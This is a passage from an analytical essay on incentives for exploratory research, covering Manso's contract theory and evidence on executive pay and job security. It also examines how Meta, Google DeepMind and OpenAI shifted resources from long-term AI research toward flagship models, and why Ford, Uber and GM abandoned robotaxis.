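| One bonus per success, dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| One bonus per success, secure job, new method takes extra effort | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Nothing for an early success, two bonuses for two successes, one for recovering from a failure, same extra effort | 0.75 | 0.87 |

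The threat of dismissal alone is enough to make her choose the conventional method, because exploring fails more often in the first period. So is a little extra effort, which in the table is worth a twentieth of a bonus for each period she spends on the new method. The last scheme brings her back to exploring, and at 0.94 bonuses on average it costs the company less than the 1.00 it would pay her for playing safe. (Manso also models a manager who is tempted to do nothing, which the example leaves out.)

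Under that last scheme, a manager who fails and then succeeds earns a bonus, while one who succeeds and then fails earns nothing. Early success is more likely from a manager who played safe, so paying for it would reward the wrong choice. When the new method is very unlikely to work, Manso would even have the company pay for the early failure itself, because failing at first can be the strongest sign that the manager tried the new method.

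The company also has to keep its promise. If it can write contracts for only one period at a time, paying for success in the first period encourages people to use the conventional method, and paying for failure encourages them to do nothing. A series of short contracts therefore costs more than a long one, and in some cases can't produce exploration at all. So if a research chief promises her staff patience, her successor can break that promise unless it is in their contracts.

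Manso suggests giving chief executives stock options that take years to become available, a lower exercise price if the shares fall, a large severance payment and some protection from dismissal. Critics of corporate pay dislike most of these measures because they reward failure. The critics have a point where the main danger is a lazy manager, since Manso finds that the threat of dismissal helps in that case.

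Companies also struggle to persuade employees that they will tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that ran experiments in 25 branches, with its own central fund and a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the team was trying to win acceptance inside the bank, and too many failures would undermine that. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

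### Testing the model

Manso and his colleague Ederer tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran an imaginary lemonade stand and could look for a better place to put it. They report in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* that people explored more under a contract that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. By the end, 80% of that group had found the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage with no bonuses and 40% of those on ordinary pay for performance, which rewarded every success, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*.

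*Incentives and Creativity*, a working paper by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, funds a person for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, mostly funds defined projects, reviews them sooner and is less forgiving when a scientist asks for more money. The charity's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on government grants, and they moved into new subjects more often. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

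The comparison isn't perfect. The charity picks its scientists, and its committee may see promise that a publication record doesn't show. Its support also brings prestige and dependable money, which would help even if the charity didn't tolerate failure. Most of these people worked at universities, where senior scientists seldom lose their jobs over a cancelled project.

### Pay and job security in companies

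*Incentives to R&D Directors Improve Corporate R&D Performance* (NBER, 2006) summarises Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf's study of corporate research heads, which used a confidential pay survey of 300 listed American companies from 1987 to 1998. Over roughly that period, long-term pay such as stock options rose from 0.39 to 0.87 times the research head's salary. Companies that gave more of it had more heavily cited patents, more original patents and more awards. This was true only where one person had authority over research across the whole company, as one would expect if the pay was affecting decisions. Manso adds that short-term bonuses were unrelated to Lerner and Wulf's measures of innovation.

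A company whose research is going well may also be more willing to grant options, so these figures can't show that the pay came first. *Incentives and innovation* (Francis, Hasan and Sharma, 2011) has the same limitation. It found that chief executives' long-term options were associated with more patents, but the overall sensitivity of their pay to performance was not. A 2005 rule change that made options more expensive to grant offers a slightly better test. Companies that cut options sharply had 66% lower R&D investment two years later, according to ITIF's *Firms that significantly reduce their executive stock options...* (2019), a summary of work by Hickfang and Holder. But those companies chose to cut options, and some were probably cutting spending across the board. More exposure to the share price doesn't always improve decisions either. In the drug trials Guenzel and Liu studied, it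 was associated with a greater reluctance to stop delayed projects.

The evidence on job security is cleaner. Glaeser's *Investing in Innovation and CEO Termination* studied companies that gained a tax credit for R&D, which the government passed for reasons that had little to do with any one company's chief executive. The companies invested more in research, produced more innovations and became less likely to dismiss their chief executives. They seem to have made the promise not to dismiss believable partly by making their boards less independent. Dismissals fell more at companies with longer-term projects, but not at companies with riskier ones.

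That last result suggests that boards understand waiting for results better than they understand taking risks. The research also came before the patience, the reverse of the usual account. The drawback is a weaker board, which would protect a bad chief executive just as well.

### How commercial pressure shortens the horizon

Directors' worries about losing their jobs may also reduce innovation. *Director Job Security and Corporate Innovation*, by Lü, Wu and Xuan, studies laws, introduced at different times, that gave shareholders more power in director elections. After the laws took effect, companies produced fewer patents, especially exploratory ones. The effect was weaker where large investors knew something about innovation, so shareholder pressure seems to do more harm when it comes from people who can't judge the work.

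Quarterly earnings reports renew that pressure every three months. Under American accounting rules, a company counts most research spending as a cost immediately, but spreads the cost of a factory or a processor over several years. If analysts expect a quarterly profit of $500 million and the company is on course to make exactly that, running the test that costs $30 million and is worth $69 million on average means reporting $470 million (before tax) and explaining the miss. The $69 million doesn't appear in the accounts. Manso cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would turn down a profitable project to avoid missing the quarter's forecast. The choice was hypothetical, though executives have some reason not to admit to it. He also cites evidence that short-term behaviour is more common among chief executives near retirement and in companies whose big investors buy and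 sell shares frequently.

A private company doesn't have to report quarterly profits, but it may have to raise more money before its research is finished. After a successful test, the example idea is worth about $367 million, net of the $300 million it costs to develop. If the company must get through two more rounds of fundraising before the idea earns anything, and has an 80% chance of surviving each, the idea is worth only about $127 million. At 60% each, the company would expect to lose $60 million by developing it. A leader facing the lower odds has a long-term reason to move the team to a demonstration for investors, because the demonstration improves the odds for everything else in the company.

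Fundraising can also help research. Some startups exist because investors backed an idea that a larger company wouldn't. Manso notes that founders of venture-backed companies usually earn little from early successes and a lot from a sale or listing years later, which is close to his ideal contract. He also cites a finding that startups were more innovative when their venture capitalists were more tolerant of failure.

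A company preparing to list on the stock market gains most from results that arrive before the listing. It has to show outsiders several years of accounts, and they can check revenue more easily than they can judge whether a research idea is promising. Research that will produce results two years after the listing lowers profits before it and may add little to the share price. Leaders want a good share price even when shareholders can't remove them, so a voting structure like Anthropic's, which Fortune reported would leave public shareholders almost no control, protects the leaders' jobs more than it protects any research programme. Employees may also leave once they can sell their shares, especially those with the best ideas, because they have the most offers.

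A rival's release affects a leader's patience faster than any of these, as OpenAI's "code red" showed. The release raises the value of using the electrolyte programme's processors for the flagship model, so the programme can lose them even though its own prospects haven't changed. If the emergency lasts three months, moving the processors for three months may be the right decision. But people don't move back as easily as processors do, and a few emergencies in a row amount to a change of strategy that nobody has reviewed. Occasionally a rival's release helps researchers by proving that what they were already working on is feasible, but it makes things harder for those working on something else.

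### The case for commercial pressure

Many long-term programmes should end, but a lab with no commercial pressure may have nobody who wants to end them. Manso points out that even venture capitalists have an incentive to fund projects for too long, because their pay works like an option on each one. The National Science Board complained in 1992 that companies were putting "the needs of today's customers" ahead of longer-term goals. Lerner and Wulf studied changes in research heads' pay over the same period and found no damage to research, but they warn that their measures might miss groundbreaking work and that the effects might not show for decades.

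In Manso's model, a manager who explores a new method drops it after one failure, but the company keeps her on and pays her properly for the next attempt. A lab that closes programmes quickly and gives the staff good new problems follows the model more closely than one that keeps every programme open for fear of discouraging people.

Feedback matters for the same reason. In the model, a manager who doesn't know whether the new method worked can't switch, so a company that wants exploration must tell her promptly. Customers give this feedback quickly and bluntly. The electrolyte team learned only at its third review that battery makers needed recipes they could manufacture. A paying customer would probably have told them in the first year, and the team could have spent two years on the right problem.

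This argument is much weaker when the doubt is technical, because sales are almost useless for judging whether an unfinished method will ever work. The technical test in the earlier example let through most of the feasible ideas and stopped most of the others. A rule that ended anything without revenue after two years might stop all the ideas, since neither a sound electrolyte method nor a hopeless one would have customers by then.

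Language models are an easier case than batteries because a lab can give users a half-finished improvement and see within days where it fails. Pressure to release may well improve this research, since commercial use provides technical evidence. A team that needs three years of laboratory measurements before it has anything to release faces the same pressure but can't learn from users during that time.

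## What happened to long-term research at Meta, Google and OpenAI?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the race to build better language models has changed research at Meta, Google and OpenAI, and all three have moved people and processors towards their main models. Mark Zuckerberg still runs Meta, Sundar Pichai still runs Google, and OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman only briefly in 2023. The leaders who changed were the heads of the laboratories, so these companies are a better test of what a lab head can change than of what a new chief executive does.

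### Meta and the FAIR lab

Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded Meta's research lab in December 2013, when the company was still called Facebook. Scientists at the lab, known as FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), worked on computer vision, speech, robotics and many other subjects. *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) draws on interviews with seven former Meta employees. One researcher, who left FAIR in 2021, recalled that people could propose work in almost any field of AI and simply start on it.

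In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and many researchers left. ChatGPT then made Meta look far behind, but FAIR still had people who could help it catch up, and they built Llama, the first freely available language model that could rival those of the leading companies. Meta had paid for nine years of research without knowing which subjects would matter, and that research had option value because Meta could start at once when language models became important.

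Llama's success did not protect the lab. The Information reported in September 2023 that many of the model's creators had left after a fight over computing power with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. More than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months of its publication. Two of those who left helped found the French company Mistral AI. After Llama 2, a new product group called GenAI took over the model. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI into one group, a change that a former FAIR leader described to Goldman as a "blow".

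By April 2025 FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, was leaving, and GenAI's Llama 4 had disappointed outside researchers. Former employees, some of them unnamed, told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta would not confirm or deny this. LeCun, who was temporarily running FAIR, said the lab was not dying and described "a new beginning". He argued that FAIR could return to long-term research on machines that understand the world, reason and plan, because GenAI now handled the products. Neither side was neutral, and some of the critics had left in 2021 or 2023, so they knew about the latest allocations only second-hand. LeCun was helping to look for Pineau's successor.

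In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025). In October Wang told staff that the division would cut about 600 jobs. The cuts affected FAIR and the AI product and infrastructure teams, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (Nusca, 2025). TBD Lab, which works on Meta's large language models, was not cut and was still hiring.

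Wang justified the cut in the memo by arguing that a smaller team would decide faster because it would need fewer conversations. Saving money was probably not the main aim. Even if each of the 600 jobs cost $1 million a year, cutting them would save less than 1% of the $72 billion Meta had promised to invest in AI that year. But the argument about speed fits product teams better than FAIR, because slow decisions matter less in a lab working on ten-year questions.

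In November, seven months after LeCun's new beginning at FAIR, the Financial Times reported that he had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company. The newspaper cited people familiar with the conversations. LeCun wanted to build "world models", systems that learn how the world works from video and spatial data instead of text alone. He has said they may take about a decade to mature.

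### Was it Zuckerberg or Wang?

FAIR lost most of its standing within Meta before Wang arrived. By then Meta had moved the lab into Reality Labs, given Llama to a product group and put the lab in the same division as that group. Many of the lab's best-known researchers had also left. Zuckerberg, who founded the lab, was chief executive throughout, so its decline did not come from a new leader dropping a predecessor's project.

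The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT made other uses of FAIR's people and processors more valuable. Even a patient founder might have moved some of them. It's harder to justify moving so much that the lab lost its long-term leader, and Zuckerberg's own opinion probably mattered in that decision. LeCun had publicly argued that language models would never reason and plan as people do, while Zuckerberg had staked Meta's AI strategy on them. Another lab head could not easily have settled that disagreement.

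The selection effect applies to Wang too, because Zuckerberg hired him after Llama 4 fell short. Someone hired to catch up in language models was likely to favour the team that builds them. Wang may still have decided how many of the 600 job cuts came from FAIR, and a different head might have given the lab a fixed budget and a separate reporting line. Outsiders would need to know what Zuckerberg asked for when he hired Wang to tell how much difference Wang made.

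Some former insiders thought the change was right. Erik Meijer, whose research team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions, and that industrial labs should work closely with product teams. Llama fits this view poorly. Meta could recover quickly because the researchers were its own employees, whereas a university group might have had the same knowledge but no reason to build Meta's model.

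### What Meta got, and what is left of FAIR

Meta's models improved in 2026. In August, Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, said that Google's strongest released model was behind those of Meta and several other companies (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). By late October, Meta had a new model, Muse Wonder, which scored 1,659 on a test of knowledge work, compared with 1,609 for Google's newest model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). On the usual version of that scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons.

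Artificial Analysis ranked Google's model first that month on its broader Intelligence Index. Meta has recovered from Llama 4 but has not taken the overall lead.

These results can't show whether cutting FAIR helped, because the new division also had billions of dollars, new staff and a new leader. If the former employees were right that FAIR had little computing power, Meta gained little by taking some of it away.

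FAIR had about 1,000 employees in early 2025, according to the Financial Times. The 600 job cuts were spread across FAIR and two other groups, so they probably left FAIR with more than 400 people, before counting resignations. That is still a large lab, but it has lost its founder, who had set its long-term goal, and it no longer builds the company's main model. Its remaining researchers need enough of Meta's processors to test their ideas at scale, and Meta does not publish their share.

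### Google merges its two labs

Until 2023 Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Brain had produced practical things such as sentence completion in Gmail, while DeepMind concentrated on long-term problems in science and mathematics. 94040's *Google* quotes a former senior engineer who told WIRED that Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, "let people do their thing", while Demis Hassabis's DeepMind "felt like an army".

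ChatGPT led Google to declare a "code red" and then to merge its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google said a single team backed by its computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and took on research that would power Google's next products. Google later put the Gemini app team under him too, which it said in *The AI opportunity* would get new models into the app faster.

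So DeepMind began turning towards products under Hassabis, who had sponsored AlphaFold. He seems to have delegated most of the work on Gemini. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said he reduced his role in managing Gemini soon after starting it in 2023. In June 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. Kavukcuoglu, who moved from London to California, was to bring the models into products faster, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*.

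Five people told Cai that by August 2026 Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. Hassabis confirmed the main point in a memo to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis' *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). He wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and other leads, "as they have been for a while".

### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini, the Gemini app and what Pichai called frontier AI research. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nobody took over his title of chief executive. Google announced the same day that Dean was leaving with three colleagues. A spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected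 (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) describes two competing explanations for Hassabis's step back. Hassabis says he expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) fairly soon and wants time to influence what happens. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role. Outsiders mostly connected the change to Google's late models. Gemini 3 led the field in November 2025, but rivals soon overtook it. Pichai then promised the next major model for June 2026. Most people expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

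Both explanations could be right. Hassabis had already left the daily management of Gemini to others, and a company in a hurry has good reason to give formal authority to the person doing the job. Model delays may explain the timing, but the change had started at least a year earlier, so August 2026 is a poor starting point for measuring Kavukcuoglu's effect on research.

Pichai may not have been the only one pushing. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin holds no executive title, but two people told Cai that he had urged key staff to go all in on Gemini, and one said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises a report that cites a dozen current and former insiders, who saw control moving from London to California. Most of the studies of executives would miss this kind of influence because they compare people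 by job title.

### What DeepMind's staff feared

Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that losing Hassabis as chief executive without a replacement would reduce the lab's independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and denied that power was shifting to California.

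Two of Cai's sources said the teams that Google moved out of DeepMind in August had nontechnical jobs, so the move did not by itself take any research programme away from the lab. Another source said that leaders in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce AI chips. This could just mean better planning, but it could also mean that cloud customers will get more of the chips. In that case, the lab could keep its formal autonomy and still lose the chips that exploratory work needs.

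The departures of Dean and Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's original technical leaders, may matter more to long-term work than Hassabis's new title. Three people told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. If these accounts are accurate, the executives who protected that research were one level below Hassabis, and the programmes lost them on the day that attention was on him.

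Kavukcuoglu wrote to staff that his main focus was "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", Axios reported. This doesn't settle which other programmes he will keep.

### What happened to Gemini 4 and the longer-term work

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, eight weeks after the change. The model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, 23 points above Google's previous large model and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Bloomberg reported that some employees had found it lacking in internal tests, and Google called this inaccurate. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that everyone could use the model.

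Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on the index on 28 October. It came second on the firm's measure of coding agents, where Google had long done badly. Google opened it to the public on 10 November, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. It scored 61 on the index, third behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

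The dates don't fit well with the idea that a new leader turned the lab around. Google had said in July that its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" was under way for the next generation of models (9to5Google, *What Google has teased about Gemini 4*, 2026). An engineer told Nolan early in August that coding was already a big focus. Kavukcuoglu was overseeing the models before his promotion, so he deserves some credit for Gemini 4 and some responsibility for Gemini 3.5 Pro missing its dates.

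There is less evidence about the longer-term work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page still linked to Genie, which generates interactive worlds, SIMA, an agent that plays in virtual 3D worlds, and models for robots. Google presumably hasn't closed these programmes. But the same menu lists AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that made DeepMind famous a decade ago, so a listed project may have few people still working on it. Staff numbers and compute allocation would be better evidence, but Google doesn't publish either by programme.

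One kind of uncertain research, on recursive self-improvement, seems to have gained. A source told Cai that Brin had used his influence to steer resources towards this goal, the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. Nobody knows how far that can go, so it is as speculative as many things a company might cut. But unlike progress on protein structures or robotics, any progress on it would help Gemini directly.

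### OpenAI's code red and Jerry Tworek

OpenAI kept its chief executive and research chiefs during this period. Nolan reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, putting ChatGPT ahead of other work after Gemini 3's test results and Google's fast user growth threatened its lead.

Jerry Tworek left the following month, after nearly seven years. He had worked on GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and he ran the team that built OpenAI's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The Decoder read this as a criticism of Altman's focus on products. But people close to Tworek told the Financial Times about a dispute he had with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, over models that keep learning, and the remark could just as easily refer to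 that.

Tworek resigned soon after the code red, but his dispute with Pachocki probably started earlier, because people rarely resign within a month of first losing an argument about technical direction. The code red may have convinced him that he would not win the argument later.

OpenAI says it has not given up on exploration. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, says that foundational research takes most of its compute. By this account, Tworek lost a technical argument inside a company that still funds plenty of long-term work. His allies say that anything outside language models struggles to get processors. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Chen has to recruit researchers who care about freedom and Tworek's allies were speaking anonymously about a friend.

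How OpenAI has since used its compute could help show which account is right. If it has given substantial compute to models that keep learning, using a method Pachocki prefers, the disagreement was mainly about method. If nobody there has had enough processors to test the idea at scale, Tworek's allies were probably right about the company's priorities.

Tworek's reasoning models came from an idea that had once been unpopular inside OpenAI, but the company had backed it. It later refused another of his uncertain ideas. Altman was chief executive both times, so his patience can't explain the difference. The reasoning work built on the language models that OpenAI already had, while Tworek's next idea seems to have competed with them, at least in Pachocki's view. Processors were also scarcer by then, because OpenAI had far more users to serve.

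### How the three companies compare

| | Meta | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed | Wang took over AI in June 2025, and LeCun left | Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind in August 2026, and Dean and Vinyals left | No change at the top, but Tworek left in January 2026 |
| What shrank | FAIR's staff and its role in building models | Probably research unrelated to Gemini | Video generation, AI for science and Tworek's plans |
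| What grew | TBD Lab | Gemini 4, with four releases in seven weeks | Work on ChatGPT |
| On the record | Wang's memo, and replies from LeCun and Meta | Memos from Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu | Tworek's message to his team, and Chen's account |
| From unnamed people | Much of the criticism of FAIR's treatment | Brin's influence, and the freedom of staff under Dean and Vinyals | The refused requests and the dispute with Pachocki |

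The accounts of Google and OpenAI depend more on unnamed sources than the account of Meta, where the job cuts and Llama's move to GenAI would be clear without them. If the anonymous accounts of Tworek's departure from OpenAI are wrong, the remaining evidence shows only that he resigned politely. Cai's account of Google is somewhat stronger because it draws on interviews with seven people and Hassabis's memo supports part of it.

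Rivals' successes came before most of these changes. ChatGPT came before Google's merger and Meta's GenAI group, and Gemini 3 came before OpenAI's code red. By the time Brin spoke to several hundred DeepMind employees in April 2026, Anthropic had overtaken Google. Three companies with different leaders all moved resources towards their main models, which is good reason to think competition caused much of this shift. This evidence isn't conclusive, since executives at these companies also hire from one another and read the same news.

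Meta and Google appointed new lab heads after problems with their models. Llama 4 had disappointed before Meta hired Wang, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was late before Google promoted Kavukcuoglu. This resembles what Fee and colleagues found, that big changes at companies followed chief executive departures that boards had probably chosen. At Meta and Google, though, the chief executives chose the new lab heads.

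Zuckerberg and Altman also reversed their own earlier decisions. Zuckerberg had founded FAIR, and Altman was running OpenAI when it launched Sora. The theories about reputation predict that leaders will resist such reversals, but a rival's breakthrough may make them easier, because saying that the world has changed is less embarrassing for a chief executive than saying that the original idea was bad. If so, competition shortens a programme's life both by raising the value of the processors and by giving the sponsor an excuse to end its support.

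The companies differed in how they treated work they no longer favoured. Meta cut jobs. OpenAI refused new requests and closed some programmes. Google moved people to other projects and invested in a company that its departing scientists were starting. Google could afford this more easily than OpenAI, whose business depends on its models, so the difference isn't clear evidence that Pichai is more patient than Altman.

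### Work that went on elsewhere

Google is backing Discovery Loop, which Dean and Vinyals founded with Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's collaborator of more than two decades, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. According to GeekWire, they want to automate scientific research by having AI propose experiments, run them, judge the results and try again thousands of times. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Google provided some of the founding money and has promised computing power for at least a year. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures have also invested.

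Dean told Wired that the idea for Discovery Loop had come together only in recent weeks, so it isn't simply a continuation of an old Google programme. The founders left behind teams that kept working at Google, and some of those people were anxious about their projects.

Google's investment lets it profit if an uncertain effort succeeds, while paying only a small part of the cost and leaving the management to others. Google is also supplying computing power, its scarcest resource. If Discovery Loop has a firm contract, its founders may have a stronger claim on that power than they would have had if they had stayed. Pichai treats contracts with cloud customers as close to untouchable, while exploratory teams inside Google can lose their processors whenever Google needs them for the next Gemini. But the arrangement is firm only for the first year, after which Google could decide it wants the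 chips back.

LeCun's company is closer to a real continuation, since he is pursuing the kind of machine he had described as FAIR's goal a few months before he decided to leave. When the news came out in November 2025, he was in early talks to raise money. He estimates that the work will take about a decade, so the end of 2026 is probably too early to tell whether world models work as he hopes. Funding is the more immediate risk. If a startup has to raise money every two years and has an 80% chance of succeeding each time, its chance of getting through five rounds is about one in three. FAIR never had to raise money, although it depended on Zuckerberg's continued support.

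Mistral AI shows that investors will back researchers who leave Meta. Two of its founders had worked on Llama, and by April 2025 the company was worth $6 billion. But Mistral makes language models, which customers were already buying, so its success is weak evidence that a research programme with a ten-year horizon can survive outside Meta.

Tworek had not announced where he was going when he left. His idea may be harder to pursue elsewhere than LeCun's because a fair test would take many processors, and OpenAI had far more than a new company can easily buy. Investors could also lose a lot of money if his doubters were right that the idea was unpromising.

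## Why did companies decide differently about self-driving cars?

Meta, Google and OpenAI were all reacting to ChatGPT and to one another, so it is hard to separate their leaders' choices from the pressure they shared. Self-driving cars make a better comparison, because the companies that tried to build them made opposite decisions. Ford, Uber, General Motors (GM) and Google's parent company Alphabet all spent billions of dollars on driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Ford, Uber and GM stopped, while Alphabet continued, and its robotaxi company, Waymo, now operates in 15 American cities.

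The four companies faced the same technical question over the same years, often with the same engineers. Brian Salesky, who co-founded Ford's partner Argo AI, had helped start Google's self-driving project, and his co-founder Peter Rander came from Uber. Chris Urmson led Google's team and later ran the company that bought Uber's self-driving unit.

### Ford and Argo AI

Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, agreed to invest $1 billion in Argo in February 2017, when the startup was a few months old. Three months later Ford replaced him with Jim Hackett, who kept Argo and brought in Volkswagen as a second backer. In 2020 Volkswagen contributed $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit worth $1.6 billion. Jim Farley succeeded Hackett that October. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reports that Ford closed Argo two years later and took a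 charge of $2.7 billion.

Farley said that profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off and that Ford might not have to create the technology itself. His finance chief, John Lawler, expected to wait more than five years for a return. CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* reports that Doug Field, who ran technology, thought robotaxis needed a breakthrough and that their laser and radar sensors were too expensive for mass production. Ford had $32 billion in cash and could have kept paying, but it preferred to spend the money on driver-assistance systems, which customers were already buying.

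The closure looks like a new leader shedding an inherited unit, and it came within the three-year period when, according to Pan and colleagues, new chief executives do this most. But Argo had also looked for other investors and found none, although it had been considering a stock market listing only 18 months earlier. People with no loyalty to Fields or Farley apparently shared Ford's doubts. Their refusal isn't fully independent evidence, since few investors want to join a company whose main backer may be leaving. Volkswagen's exit is even weaker evidence, because people familiar with the matter said Ford's decision prompted it.

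Many of Argo's 2,000 employees moved to Ford or Volkswagen. In 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, where former Argo engineers work on driver assistance. Ford has since said it plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets the driver look away from the road in some conditions.

### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick started its self-driving unit in 2015, largely with academics from Carnegie Mellon University. He resigned as chief executive in June 2017, and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him that August. By then Waymo was suing Uber, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had put in charge of the programme, had taken trade secrets from Google. Khosrowshahi settled the case, as Fortune (2018) recounts. In March 2018 one of the unit's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and that summer Uber gave up on self-driving trucks.

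Khosrowshahi could have closed the whole unit then, but in 2019 he raised $1 billion for it from Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and the investment firm SoftBank. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020).

The unit was spending about $500 million a year, so the new money would last until about the end of 2021. Then the pandemic hit Uber's main business, and the company cut 3,700 jobs and dropped several expensive projects to make a profit in 2021. *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that SoftBank and another Uber investor, Benchmark, spent months privately urging Khosrowshahi to reconsider. SoftBank had put $333 million into the unit only the year before.

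A manager in the unit also warned Khosrowshahi in a 2020 email that the car struggled with simple routes. After five years and about $2.5 billion, it couldn't drive more than half a mile without a problem, according to a report in The Information quoted in Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*.

In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Urmson's startup, Aurora. Tech Brew's *Uber divests future tech bets* (2020) puts "sell" in quotation marks because Uber also gave Aurora $400 million in cash. In return, Uber got 26% of a company worth $10 billion on paper, a board seat for Khosrowshahi, and a promise that Aurora's cars would launch on Uber's network. The unit's implied value had fallen by 45% in a year. Uber stopped spending $500 million a year on the programme but, without investing more, kept a share of the potential gains if self-driving cars succeeded.

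Uber's board probably didn't hire Khosrowshahi to make cuts like this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*, he said his discipline about profit was probably one reason the board chose him. But he also thinks he was the least objectionable candidate to two factions, neither of which could get its own candidate chosen. A board that divided is unlikely to have had an agreed plan for self-driving cars. He also kept the unit for more than three years.

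### GM and Cruise

GM bought Cruise, a startup with fewer than 50 people, for $1 billion in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it before ending its robotaxi work. Mary Barra was GM's chief executive throughout. She had forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In October 2022, as Ford was closing Argo, GM still expected $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025.

GM had better reasons for optimism than Ford. Cruise was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco, and it was the first company to charge for such rides there. Barra had also made the decision to buy Cruise, whereas Farley had inherited Argo. Either difference could explain why the two carmakers made opposite decisions in the same month.

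On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her 20 feet. Regulators accused Cruise of withholding information about what happened. California suspended its permits, and Cruise took its cars off the road everywhere. Its co-founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and almost the entire executive team left the company, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024).

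For more than a year GM repeated that it was committed to Cruise. It hired new executives and resumed testing in Houston and other cities. Cruise cost it $1.3 billion in 2024 and earned very little. On 10 December 2024 Barra suddenly ended the robotaxi business. Mathews (2024) reports in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* that she cited the time and expense of expanding it and an increasingly competitive market. GM expected to save $1 billion a year. It moved Cruise's engineers to self-driving features for the cars it sells, so it redirected the work as well as cancelling the robotaxis. In October 2025 GM announced that it would sell an "eyes-off" Cadillac in 2028, the same year as Ford.

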